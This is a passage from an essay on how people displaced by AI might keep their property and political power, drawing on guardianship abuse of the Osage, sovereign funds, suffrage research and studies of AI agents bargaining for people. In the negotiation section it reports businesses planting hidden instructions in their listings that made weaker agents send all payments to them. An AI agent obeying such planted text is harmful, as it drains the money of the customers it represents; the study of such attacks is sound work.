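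Supported decision-making, in which a supporter explains the options and the person keeps the legal right to decide, would not work for somebody with advanced dementia. It could suit people in an AI economy better than guardianship, because they would still be able to understand explanations and make choices. An AI system could advise them without gaining the power to overrule them. But a supporter can influence someone by choosing what to explain, and a very capable AI system might do this so well that the legal right to decide would mean little.

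The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states, revised its guardianship act in 2017 to encourage alternatives of this kind. The new version also gives guardians clearer instructions for making decisions and provides forms to help courts judge what an adult needs. By late 2018, 18 states had passed some version of the commission's guardianship law, but only Maine had passed the new one. Most states already required courts to consider less restrictive options, but according to the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, courts often did little to enforce that requirement.

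### What guardians prevent

Audits are meant to find faults, and none of these compared wards with similar people who had no guardian. Some adults were already losing their money when a court intervened. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, described a conservator who discovered that a pastor was about to take a woman's money and assets, and called the police in time to prevent it. Both she and the 104-year-old woman whose supposed granddaughter had emptied her bank account were in more danger from someone they trusted than from the stranger a court had appointed.

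The audit figures are also consistent with many guardians being honest. In 88% of Minnesota's audits, the auditor had no concern about loss or misuse. A son who forgets to file a report may still visit his mother every day. Affection doesn't always prevent abuse, as the beachwear purchases suggest, but it may explain why a system with so little supervision has not produced even more of it. An AI system without such attachment would need closer checks than the courts have given to relatives.

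Stricter rules can also leave wards worse off if they drive guardians away, because a judge may then have to choose between a bad guardian and none. Judges and court staff in Minnesota already struggle to find people willing to serve, and a staff member at a state ombudsman's office told the legislative auditor that professional guardians are poorly paid. In 2024 the state made guardians liable for harm they cause through gross negligence or through reckless or wilful misconduct. One professional guardian stopped taking new cases in response, and others worried about frivolous lawsuits.

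AI guardians might end this shortage, because a court could immediately replace one with another copy of the same system. But the copy would probably have the same faults. A judge who removed an AI guardian for bad decisions would need a different system and a way to tell whether it was better.

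## What became of groups with legal title and no power

In the early 1920s the Osage, a Native American people in Oklahoma, were among the richest people in the world, but many of them could not spend their own money freely because a court had put a guardian in charge of it. Few of them had ever depended on wages. *Culture Clash* (Webb-Storey, 1998) recounts that they had bought their reservation from the Cherokee for 74 cents an acre and that white sharecroppers farmed much of it. A federal agent reported in 1889 that rents and payments from an earlier land sale had made the Osage almost independent of labour. Then oil companies found a large oil field under the reservation. Hanson and Assadi expect people to live on income from property in much the same way once AI does the work.

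### Oil that the whole tribe owned

In 1906 Congress passed a law, negotiated with the Osage, that divided the surface of the reservation among the tribe's members, who numbered 2,229 when the roll closed. The tribe kept ownership of the oil and gas underneath. As trustee, the US government leased these minerals to oil companies and credited each member with an equal share of the income. The right to one share is called a headright. Members who sold their land kept their headrights, which passed to their heirs, even if the heirs were white.

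According to the legal history website Famous Trials, the average payment rose from $221 in 1915 to $12,400 in 1923, or roughly $200,000 in today's money.

Congress doubted that the Osage could manage so much money. Under the 1906 law, adults needed a "certificate of competency" from the Secretary of the Interior before they could sell land. A 1912 law let Oklahoma's county courts appoint guardians for Osages they judged incompetent (reproduced in Rarick, *Lands Allotted Among the Osage Indians*, 1978). The Interior Department could investigate a guardian and complain to the court, but the court made the decision. In 1921 Congress lifted the limits on land sales by adults with less than half Indian ancestry. It also capped payments to adults without a certificate at $1,000 a quarter. Many Osages therefore lost control of their money partly because of their ancestry.

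The Osage had enforceable rights against their trustee. In *Work v. Mosier* (1923), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they could ask a judge to decide which kinds of oil income the Secretary of the Interior had to share out. They had much less protection once the money reached a guardian. In 1919 a county court judged an Osage woman, Rosa Lasley, incompetent, and in 1921 the Secretary refused to pay her guardian any more money unless he put it in government bonds or bank deposits. The guardian sued, and in *Work v. Lynn* (1924) the Court ruled that he could draw only $1,000 a quarter, not her full share, but that only the county court could tell him how to invest it.

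### Guardians and the courts that chose them

*Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians* (Zitkala-S̈a, Fabens and Sniffen, 1924) described how those county courts worked, mostly for other tribes in eastern Oklahoma. The three investigators estimated that there were about 4,000 professional guardians, whose wards' estates ranged from a few thousand dollars to millions. When someone found oil on a Native American's land, a guardian would ask the court to declare the owner incompetent. State law limited each guardian to five wards, but five rich wards could pay for a guardian's fine house and expensive car.

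Few people nearby had reason to object. Banks wanted the guardian's deposits, shopkeepers wanted the ward's business, the guardian's friends wanted loans, and the judge wanted to be re-elected.

Bonnin attended a hearing in Osage County about Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee widow who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband. The headrights brought in at least $15,000 a year. Her guardian told her that she had no money and gave her $1.50 or $2.50 at a time, which he called a personal loan. When she moved to another county to be near her parents, he took her car and furniture and put a notice in a newspaper warning people not to give her credit. Her baby fell ill. She could get only one doctor, and he left when he heard about the notice. The guardian refused to pay for another, and the baby died. The former judge who had appointed the guardian represented him at the hearing,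 and the court dismissed her case within half an hour.

The report's publisher, the Indian Rights Association, was a campaigning organisation, and the investigators did not choose their cases at random. A House subcommittee took testimony to test the accusations, and the record runs to 500 pages, according to the bookseller Buckingham Books. A better guide to the scale among the Osage is a government study, cited by Webb-Storey from an earlier history, which estimated that about 600 guardians had made $8 million disappear by December 1924. That is about $13,000 per guardian, slightly more than a headright paid in 1923.

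### Losing money without losing title

Osage wards lost much of their money through transactions that looked ordinary on paper. A ward paid a guardian $1,200 a year on average, nearly 10% of what a headright earned in 1923. Some shopkeepers charged wards three or four times the usual price, and some guardians took payments from car dealers for bringing in customers. Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror* explains that wards with very small allowances had to borrow from their guardians, who then took assets worth far more than the debts.

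A blind Osage man named Gratomesahe had a former county judge as his guardian. Bonnin reported that the guardian sold a property worth $2,400 to his own sister-in-law for $1, and that she sold it to Gratomesahe for $4,800. Trust law's rule against self-dealing is meant to prevent such sales, but someone has to ask a court to apply it, and the guardian had been a judge of the local court.

Bloomberg's *The Association*, an episode of an investigative podcast, describes how the Drummond family had several roles in handling Osage money at once. The brothers owned a store that charged high prices, served as guardians, and could borrow Osage money from other guardians. They also handled the estates of Osages who had died, and approved their own claims against those estates. In 1924 the Interior Department sued 25 guardians, who all avoided prosecution by settling out of court.

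Some people killed to get headrights. William Hale, a rich landowner, planned the murders of several relatives of Mollie Burkhart, an Osage woman married to his nephew Ernest. As her relatives died, their headrights could pass to her, and from her to her husband. A register from the time, held by the National Archives, lists Ernest as guardian of the couple's children. Hale and Ernest received life sentences and later got parole. Courts convicted five men of killing five people, three of whom were Osage, but the American Bar Association gives an official count of 24 murders and mentions some evidence of hundreds. According to the Osage Nation, the coroner's office falsified death certificates.

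If nobody suspected the killers, they would inherit the headright under the law, without having to forge a deed or bribe a clerk.

Courts sometimes protected Osage heirs. In December 1926 Paul Peace, a full-blood Osage, made a will that left his white wife a third of his estate. He died two months later, and his family believed someone had murdered him. His wife claimed nearly the whole estate, but his family fought her for years and won in the state supreme court.

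### The 1925 law and what it left open

Congress responded to the thefts and murders with *An Act To amend the Act of Congress of March 3, 1921* (1925). The act made guardians account for what they had received and return anything above $4,000 a year for each adult. Courts needed the Interior Department's approval to appoint new guardians for most Osages. Anyone convicted of killing an Osage could not inherit from the victim, and only heirs of Indian blood could inherit headrights from Osages with at least half Indian ancestry.

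The inheritance rule did not apply to people who were already married, so a white man with an Osage wife could still inherit her headright unless a court convicted him of killing her. Rarick adds that people apparently got round the rule by using Mexican Indians as heirs, until Congress in 1950 required heirs to be US citizens with an ancestor on an official tribal roll.

The law also moved control from guardians to federal officials, who could now pay an Osage's medical bills from the money they held. Nobody reviewed the charges. Between 1926 and 1930, slightly more than 1,000 Osages under federal control paid doctors and hospitals $2.3 million, or about $2,300 each. Some Osages had to bribe officials to get their own savings, according to Webb-Storey.

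By 1996 non-Osage people owned 559 of the 2,229 headrights, or 25%. The Osage Minerals Council (2021), which represents headright owners, put the share at about 26% and said the owners included churches and universities. Some of these institutions wanted to give their headrights back, but a 1984 law prevents gifts and requires owners to offer their headrights for sale to certain buyers in a fixed order. Herrera reported for Osage News that the Osage chief called the law a "one-way street". No non-Osage owner had transferred a headright under the law in more than twenty years.

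The tribe also sued the federal government for mismanaging its money. The two sides settled for $380 million in 2011, after 11 years. According to the Department of the Interior's *United States and Osage Tribe Announce $380 Million Settlement*, the payment covered losses to the tribe's trust funds and interest on them. Lawyers received $34 million, and the rest came to about $155,000 for each headright, but many of the people who had suffered the losses had died by then.

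### Why other owners did not object

In property law's favor, the Osage never lost the mineral estate itself, and the Osage Minerals Council was still announcing payments to headright owners in September 2026. Osages lost much of their individually owned land to sales and swindles within a generation, but nobody could trick one person into selling the tribe's oil. A fund that owned AI companies on everyone's behalf could copy this by making it impossible for people to sell their shares, though it would still need to protect the payments.

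Assadi attributes the expulsion of the Cherokees to racist ideology and a failure to police white settlers, not to a calculation that it would be profitable. A similar argument can be made about Oklahoma, because Congress used ancestry to decide who could control their own property there, and AI systems might have no such prejudice.

But the guardians made money, and Hale's murders were carefully planned. Prejudice mainly made the Osage easier to rob, because judges and neighbours did not see the thefts as a threat to themselves. Meanwhile, oil companies bid a million dollars or more for single leases on Osage land. If taking from one group made all owners nervous, as Assadi's theory predicts, these companies should have been among the first to hold back. They seem to have understood that their own property was not at risk.

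Unlike the Tasmanians, the Osage also shared a legal system with the people who took from them. Assadi hopes that a shared system will protect people from AI. It helped the Osage keep their title and gave them courts in which to sue, but it also supplied the guardianships, debts and wills through which others took the income. His theory is about open, total expropriation, but people in Oklahoma were able to take the income without going that far.

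### Suing a trustee that writes the law

The federal government is also trustee for hundreds of thousands of individual Native Americans from other tribes. From 1887 it divided many reservations into plots and held the plots in trust. It leased them for grazing, logging and drilling, and was supposed to pay the income into an account for each owner. As owners died, their heirs inherited smaller and smaller fractions, so one plot might have hundreds of owners, each due a few cents.

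Elouise Cobell, a banker and former treasurer of the Blackfeet tribe in Montana, sued in 1996 on behalf of these account holders. She asked for a statement of the money received and paid out, the most basic thing a trustee owes. The government could not provide one because many records were missing or had never existed. During the case, it emerged that the Treasury had destroyed boxes of possibly relevant documents.

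A judge ruled in 1999 that the government had breached its duties. When an ordinary trustee loses the records, courts tend to resolve doubts in the beneficiary's favour. But the government, unlike an ordinary trustee, could change the law. In 2003, after the judge ordered a detailed accounting, Congress used a clause in a spending law to suspend the duty to carry one out for about a year. An appeals court then set aside much of his order. In 2008 another judge concluded that a proper accounting was impossible with the money Congress was willing to provide.

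The two sides settled for $3.4 billion in 2009, and Congress approved the settlement a year later. More than half was for buying the tiny fractions of land and returning them to tribes. Account holders each received $1,000 for giving up their claim to an accounting, regardless of what their accounts should have contained, and many received more under a formula. Nobody can say what share of their losses this covered, because calculating it would require the missing records.

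The beneficiaries had standing, a strong case and, for years, a sympathetic judge, but the government controlled the records, the budget for searching them and the law itself. They still won something, though they had little to withhold from the government. Hanson's advice to share a legal system with the robots therefore needs a further condition, that whoever holds people's property should not also be able to change the rules for holding it. An AI-run state that held everyone's savings could change those rules.

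### Owners with a state of their own

Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 10,000 people, had rich deposits of phosphate, a fertiliser, which Australia, Britain and New Zealand had mined cheaply when they ruled it. After independence in 1968, Nauruans took over the mines and became very rich. Their government put part of the income into a trust to support them when the phosphate ran out. Nauruans elected the parliament that made the rules, and no foreign trustee controlled the money.

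Most of Nauru's trust was gone by the early 2000s. It had bought hotels and office buildings abroad, and the government borrowed heavily against such assets to pay for its spending, which included an airline far too large for the island. The government also backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which closed within weeks. Citizens had little published information about how the trust was performing. By 2004 the best phosphate was gone and Nauru could not repay its loans, so receivers took over its properties in Australia.

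Nauru could defend its property against outsiders far better than the Osage could. In 1989 it sued Australia at the International Court of Justice over land mined before independence, and Australia settled four years later. But sovereignty did not protect Nauruans from their own agents. Their loss is evidence that electing the people who hold the money is not enough if voters cannot see what happens to it, and AI managers could make a large fund much harder to follow than Nauru's hotels. It is not evidence that property law fails, since nobody expropriated them.

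### Funds that have lasted

Norway and Alaska also saved income from a resource that would run out, and both still have the money.

| | Nauru's phosphate trust | Norway's oil fund | Alaska's Permanent Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | Included many hotels and office buildings | Entirely outside Norway, with holdings published | A broad range of assets, with published accounts |
| Limit on spending | Weak, because the government could borrow against assets | A guideline of about 3% of the fund a year | The constitution protects the principal, but not the earnings |
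| Who can change what people receive | The government | Parliament, in the annual budget | The legislature, in the annual budget, subject to the governor's veto |
| Direct payments | Royalties to landowners | None | A yearly dividend to residents |

Norway bars its fund from investing at home, so politicians cannot use it to help local companies, as politicians on American pension boards seem to have done. The central bank manages the investments, and money can leave the fund only through the national budget, so parliament has to vote on withdrawals in public. But the spending limit is only a guideline, and an ordinary majority could abandon it. Norwegians still work, vote and pay most of the taxes that run the state, so it is not yet known whether the fund would survive if they lost that leverage.

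Alaska went further and wrote its protection into the constitution in 1976. The state must deposit at least a quarter of its oil royalties and similar income in the Permanent Fund, and can use the principal only for investments. Changing this requires approval by two thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters. The fund began with a deposit of $734,000 and now holds $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). That is about $153,000 for each person who received this year's dividend.

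Alaska has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident since 1982, but the state constitution does not guarantee it. For decades a formula in state law determined the amount. In 2016, after oil revenue collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. A state senator and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 the state supreme court ruled that the legislature had to approve the dividend each year like any other spending, so the governor could veto it. The formula is still in the law, but legislators have generally approved less than it would give.

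Alaska set this year's dividend at $1,000 and added a one-off $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The dividend costs about $600 million, while the fund sent the state $3.8 billion in its last financial year. Divided equally, that $3.8 billion would have given each recipient more than $6,000.

The money pays for schools, roads and other services, and Alaskans pay no state income tax, so this is not theft. But a smaller dividend takes a larger share of income from poorer people. A $1,000 cut is 4% of a $25,000 income but only 0.4% of a $250,000 income. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, argues that lower- and middle-income families therefore bear most of the burden. Keithley campaigns for the dividend, but the arithmetic is right.

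Assadi argued that the other 49 states would not seize Alaska's wealth, and they haven't. Alaskans' dividends shrank because their own government spent the money on other things. The state's fund now provides about two thirds of the revenue that the legislature is free to spend, so legislators have a strong reason to preserve it and a weaker one to pay dividends from it. A constitution that protected such a fund but left the payments to each year's budget would give limited security to people living on a share of AI wealth.

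Legislators can also weaken the protected principal without spending any of it. Inflation reduces what the principal can buy, so the state has usually added some of the fund's earnings to it each year to compensate. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that the state added nothing for the second year running. The legislature can still spend earnings that stay outside the principal.

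## Whether votes protect people whose work is not needed

Alaskans elect the legislators who set their dividend, yet the dividend has shrunk. A vote does not guarantee a share of public money. People who lost their jobs to AI would probably still have votes, at least at first, so it matters how well those votes can protect them. Kulveit suspects that political power does not last long without economic power.

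The value of a vote is hard to measure because a government that lets poor people vote may already have been planning to spend more on them. Economists address this by comparing places where the same change to voting happened at different times or affected different numbers of people.

### What politicians did for new voters

American women gained the vote at different times, from 1869 in Wyoming Territory to 1920 in the states that waited for the Nineteenth Amendment. *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller 2008) compared child deaths before and after each change. Child mortality fell by 8–15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide, and only deaths from infectious diseases that hygiene helps prevent declined. Legislators began voting differently almost immediately after women gained the vote, and local governments spent much more on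 public health, which paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns.

States where people cared more about children might also have let women vote sooner, which would make suffrage look more effective than it was. An earlier draft, Miller (2006), *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*, gives reasons to doubt this. Child deaths did not change unusually just before the suffrage laws passed, and the effect was similar in states that had to accept women's suffrage because of the Nineteenth Amendment.

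In 1921, before politicians knew how women would vote, Congress funded a national child health programme. A historian quoted in Miller's draft thought Congress's main motive was fear of "being punished at the polls". Congress ended the funding in 1929, and by then it was clear that women did not vote as a bloc.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 let more Black southerners vote by ending literacy tests, which officials had used to turn them away whether or not they could read. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington, 2012) compared counties in states that had used the tests with counties in other southern states. For every ten percentage points of Black population, a county in a former literacy-test state gained about 5% more state money per person over the next decade and a half. In the average county this came to 12.4%. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections*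 (2015) gives 16.4%, probably from a later version of the study. Nearly three quarters of such money went to education.

White politicians made most of these decisions, and some of them had built their careers on segregation. George Wallace promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, but in the 1970s he courted Black voters. So a vote can be useful even when the people in power feel no goodwill towards the voter, and people in an automated economy might need that kind of protection.

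In Brazil in the 1990s, poor people had the right to vote, but many of their votes did not count. Voters had to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. In 1998 the state of São Paulo had 1,265 candidates for its legislature. New electronic machines showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who typed an invalid number. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, estimates that the machines in effect gave the vote to about a tenth of the electorate, mostly people with little education.

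In 1998 Brazil had only enough voting machines for municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters, and the rest got them in 2002. States where most people lived in large municipalities therefore gained most of their new votes in 1998, while more rural states gained most of theirs in 2002. Health care's share of state budgets grew faster in the urban states after 1998 and faster in the rural states after 2002. Few other causes would have affected the urban states after the first election and the rural states after the second.

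On average, the machines raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points, from about 10%. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the proportion of babies born underweight fell by about half a percentage point, from an average of 7.7%. Fujiwara found no such improvement among more educated mothers. The birthweight result is less certain than the spending result because it rests on only 27 states and is only just statistically significant.

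Most of these new voters also did work that other people needed. Black southerners and poor Brazilians had jobs and paid taxes. Many American wives had no paid job, but they ran households and raised future workers. The studies therefore cannot show how politicians would treat people who had nothing to offer except a vote. But these groups were already working before they could vote, and governments spent less on them then, so the vote brought them spending that their work alone had not.

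Extending the vote did not help everyone. *Municipal Housekeeping*, a study of women's suffrage and schools, attributes up to a third of the growth in school spending between 1920 and 1940 to the Nineteenth Amendment. White schools gained far more than Black ones, because most Black southerners still could not vote. Venkataramani, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found in *Political Power and Mortality* that after Congress extended the Voting Rights Act in 1975, deaths of children under five fell sharply, but death rates rose among white people and older non-white men.

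### Retirees who defend their pensions

American retirees somewhat resemble people whose work AI has replaced, because most of them live on pensions and savings rather than wages. They vote, donate to campaigns and write to officials more than younger adults do. In *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, the political scientist Andrea Campbell writes that they were once the least politically active age group. She attributes much of the change to Social Security, the federal pension programme that began in 1935.

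Social Security at first paid small pensions to a minority of retired people. As it grew, it gave retired people the money and free time to take part in politics and a strong reason to do so. It also gave them a shared interest, which made them easier for parties and campaign groups to organise. By the early 1980s they were more politically active than younger adults. When the Reagan administration tried in 1981 to cut benefits for early retirees and delay cost-of-living increases, they wrote to Congress in large numbers, and the proposals were soon dropped.

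Richer people usually take a larger part in politics, but *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens* (Campbell, 2002) found that poorer retirees were more likely than wealthy ones to write to officials about Social Security. They had more to lose, since the poorest two fifths got over 80% of their income from the programme, compared with 18% for the richest fifth. They also had time, as older people reported more than 12 free hours a day, compared with five for people aged 35 to 49.

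This is encouraging for people who might one day depend on payments from the state, but dependence alone does not make people powerful. Americans on welfare also rely on the government, and they take part in politics even less than their incomes and education would predict. *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of Campbell's book, attributes this to the way welfare works. Applicants have to answer personal questions from a caseworker who seems free to decide what they get, and many conclude that they have no influence over the government. Social Security, by contrast, goes to nearly everyone who reaches a certain age, and retirees feel entitled to it because they paid in.

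An income funded by AI could go to everyone, but people who had never worked could not claim to have paid for it. Alaska's dividend also goes to nearly everyone, without a caseworker, and legislators still cut it. Perhaps Alaskans resisted less because few of them live on the dividend. If so, people who relied entirely on such payments would defend them harder.

People whose work is not needed would certainly have time for politics. In Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin's *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, political pressure takes time, and old people win partly because their time is worth less in the labour market. In a later model, *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate*, the same economists add that retired people can put all their political effort into their age group, while workers divide theirs between their age group and their occupation.

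However, both advantages are relative. Retirees do well because their opponents are busy, and the owners of AI systems could have software lobby for them day and night at little cost. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI has already concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture, which means turning the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage.

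### The old and the young

Like older adults, children do little paid work, but they cannot vote. *How Federal Spending is Distributed by Age* (Smetters, 2026) reports that the US federal government spent about $43,700 on each person aged 65 or over and $4,300 on each person under 26 in the 2025 fiscal year. The younger group includes young adults, who can vote. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *How much government spending goes to children* counts children separately and finds a smaller gap, with $40,050 spent on each older adult and $6,860 on each child in 2024. It also reports a projection that children's share of the federal budget will fall from 8% in 2024 to 6% by 2035.

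Much of the gap has other causes. Older people need more medical care, most of them paid taxes towards their pensions, and states and local governments pay for most schooling. Parents can also vote with their children in mind, as many mothers seem to have done after 1920. But a government that cared only about future workers and taxpayers would favour children, and the federal government spends far more on people whose working lives are over than on children. About one in six American children lives in a family below the poverty line, according to Conversable Economist's *How Federal Spending is Distributed to the Elderly, Working Age, and Children* (2026).

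Smetters explains retirees' success with a model of three age groups. Young workers would rather invest their money than pay for other people's pensions, because investments earn more. Retired people want the pensions to continue. Middle-aged workers have the deciding votes. They side with the retired because they cannot get back the taxes they have already paid and will soon collect pensions themselves.

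In this model, retirees win because other voters expect to retire, but AI systems and their owners would not expect to end up living on a state income. Unlike today's retirees, people without work would be a majority and could win elections without allies, though they would still need someone to carry out the result.

### Why people with power share it

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer an explanation of why people get the vote. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can occasionally threaten a revolution, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war. The elite could promise to share its wealth, but everyone knows it will have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Giving the majority the vote makes the promise credible, because they can then set taxes themselves even when there is no threat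 of revolution.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the elite can pay the poor 10 a year, and the poor value each year's payment 10% less than the previous year's. A payment of 10 every year is worth 100 to the poor in total, while a revolution would be worth 40.

If the elite pays only in dangerous years, and one year in ten is dangerous, its offer is worth 19 to the poor, 10 now plus an expected 9 later. Revolting is worth 40, so they revolt unless they get the vote, which could bring them the full 100. If half of all years are dangerous, the same offer is worth 55, and the elite can prevent a revolt without giving the poor the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may help to explain why Germany, with its strong labour movement, had a welfare state before it had full democracy.

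If the elite never faces a threat of revolt, it pays nothing and shares no power. When it does face one, it can use force instead of sharing, and it will prefer force if it would lose less that way. AI could push a society towards this outcome if machines replaced soldiers.

Britain's first major extension of the vote, in 1832, fits the model well. There had been riots at home and a revolution in France, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform in order to prevent revolution. But elites also share power for reasons other than fear. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), argue that many members of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians would then have to offer useful public services instead of favours to a few.

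American women won the vote without threatening a revolution. Fifteen states gave them full or presidential voting rights between 1917 and 1919, when many were doing war work, and Arnsbarger (2023) investigates whether that work won them support in Congress. If it did, being needed helped them get the vote. In Brazil, more poor people's votes came to be counted almost by accident. Officials bought voting machines mainly to count votes faster, and the head designer called the fall in spoiled ballots "a surprise".

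### What oil does to democracy

Rulers of oil states can pay their soldiers without taxing their citizens, so these countries offer a rough test of what happens when a government needs its people less. Drago and Laine draw on the same idea in their warning about AI. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared countries from the 1970s to the 1990s and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for differences in income. Ross found evidence for three causes: low taxes and generous spending weakened demands for a say in government, rulers spent more on security forces, and fewer people moved into the industrial and service jobs that had helped people elsewhere to organise.

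Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil states may differ from other countries for reasons unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was already an absolute monarchy when geologists found oil there. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, some starting in the nineteenth century, to see whether each became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. In general the countries did not, and if anything they became more democratic.

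Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that, in Haber and Menaldo's data, oil made a move to democracy less likely only after governments took over many of the oil fields and prices soared in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. The finding makes sense if oil does its damage by putting money in rulers' hands, although researchers who divide a dataset into periods have more chances to find a pattern.

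Later work complicates this. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes, in *Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), found that rising oil income helped dictatorships survive mainly by protecting them from rival dictators. Thad Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can help democracy in very unequal countries, because a government with oil money has less need to tax the rich, who then have less reason to overthrow it. Similarly, if a tiny tax could keep everyone in comfort, as Mowshowitz expects, AI's owners might not think it worth taking away people's votes.

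Norway does not settle the argument, because it was already a democracy when it found oil, and Ross's theory is mainly about whether autocracies become democratic. Norway's government also still needs its people's work and taxes.

Nauru is a partial example of a country that did not need its citizens' work. In its rich years, Nauruans paid no income tax and foreign workers did most of the mining. Nauruans continued to elect their parliament, but they lost their money. Nauru is also tiny and has no army, so its politicians would have found it hard to rule by force.

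### Losing a vote

The suffrage studies and the record of American retirees are about using the vote, while Acemoglu and Robinson's model and most of the research on oil are about getting it. People in today's democracies already have the vote, so their main worry would be keeping it. There is much less evidence on that, and some of the most troubling comes from the American South after the Civil War.

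Black men gained a constitutional right to vote in 1870, and better school funding and labour laws followed. White southerners then drove many of them from the polls with violence and fraud. From 1890, southern states added poll taxes, literacy tests and complicated registration rules. Cascio and Washington quote a delegate to Virginia's constitutional convention of 1901–2, who said he meant to disenfranchise every Black person he legally could and "as few white people as possible". For the next fifty years, fewer than one in ten Black southerners were registered to vote. Funding for their schools fell sharply.

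Southern states kept Black citizens from voting without repealing the Fifteenth Amendment. Like the Osage, who kept their headrights while guardians took the income, Black southerners kept a legal right that local officials made almost worthless. AI systems that followed the law might have refused to turn away qualified voters, but they could also have administered a literacy test without error, and many people would have failed it because their schools were so poor.

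Southern landowners needed Black workers throughout this period, but that economic leverage did not save Black southerners' votes. This weakens the idea that democracy is safe as long as employers need people, but it does not mean that people would be safer without leverage. Black southerners recovered their votes through federal intervention and a long campaign that used the leverage they had. In 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up most of the bus company's passengers, began a boycott of the city's segregated buses that lasted more than a year.

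## Whether AI systems can represent people against other AI systems

People without economic leverage could still vote, own property and go to court, but they would have to notice when someone was cheating them. An AI representative could read a fund's accounts for them, bargain over its fees and file a complaint if money went missing. Tom Davidson relies on systems like this when he argues that people could keep their share of wealth. However, the companies and managers on the other side would also have AI systems, perhaps better ones.

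### Bargaining with the weaker agent

In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 volunteers each received $100 to spend and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the volunteers exchanged the goods afterwards.

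Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time, but only one counted. In two versions, every agent used Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Nobody learned how the versions differed until the end.

People represented by the weaker agent, Haiku, did worse than those represented by Opus. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two versions, Opus got $2.68 more on average as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, each about a fifth of the $12 median price. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference, so people could not make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions.

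They also did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they saw both sets of deals, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. If all 28 had chosen by coin toss, at least 17 would have picked Opus about one time in six.

The stakes were low, and people might examine the sale of a house more closely. An average near 4 can also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. But these participants worked for an AI company and could compare the results of four markets, which ordinary customers could not do.

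*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations over larger sums, with agents haggling over electronics, vehicles and property at real retail prices. The seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent knew only the retail price and its own budget. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators tested, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. A buyer who used the much weaker GPT-3.5 got 3.0% and paid about 2% more in total, which would be $8,000 on a $400,000 house. A seller who used GPT-3.5 against DeepSeek-R1 received 14% less.

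Some weaker agents also overspent. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, and the problem was worst when the budget was low. Other agents told the seller they had plenty to spend and then paid more than the retail price. Newer models would probably avoid many of these mistakes, but a buyer with a good agent can still lose out if the seller has a better one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, also found that more capable models secured more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off.

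Even capable AI agents can choose badly for the customers they represent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which AI agents represented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. It reports that the best agents came close to the ideal result when a search gave them the three most suitable businesses. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o representing them, by 44% with GPT-5 set to reason very little, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

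Every model also strongly tended to accept the first offer it received. First offers won 60–100% of the time and third offers hardly ever did, so a business could gain more by replying quickly than by charging less. Some businesses hid false instructions for the agents in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these almost completely, but several weaker models often sent all their payments to those businesses. All of these agents were trying to serve their customers, so the losses came from incompetence.

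People bargain imperfectly too. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) describes a chip-trading game in which groups of people without AI achieved about 54% of the possible gains, partly because they preferred cautious, even swaps. People might therefore still do better with a mediocre agent than with none.

### Agents with someone else to please

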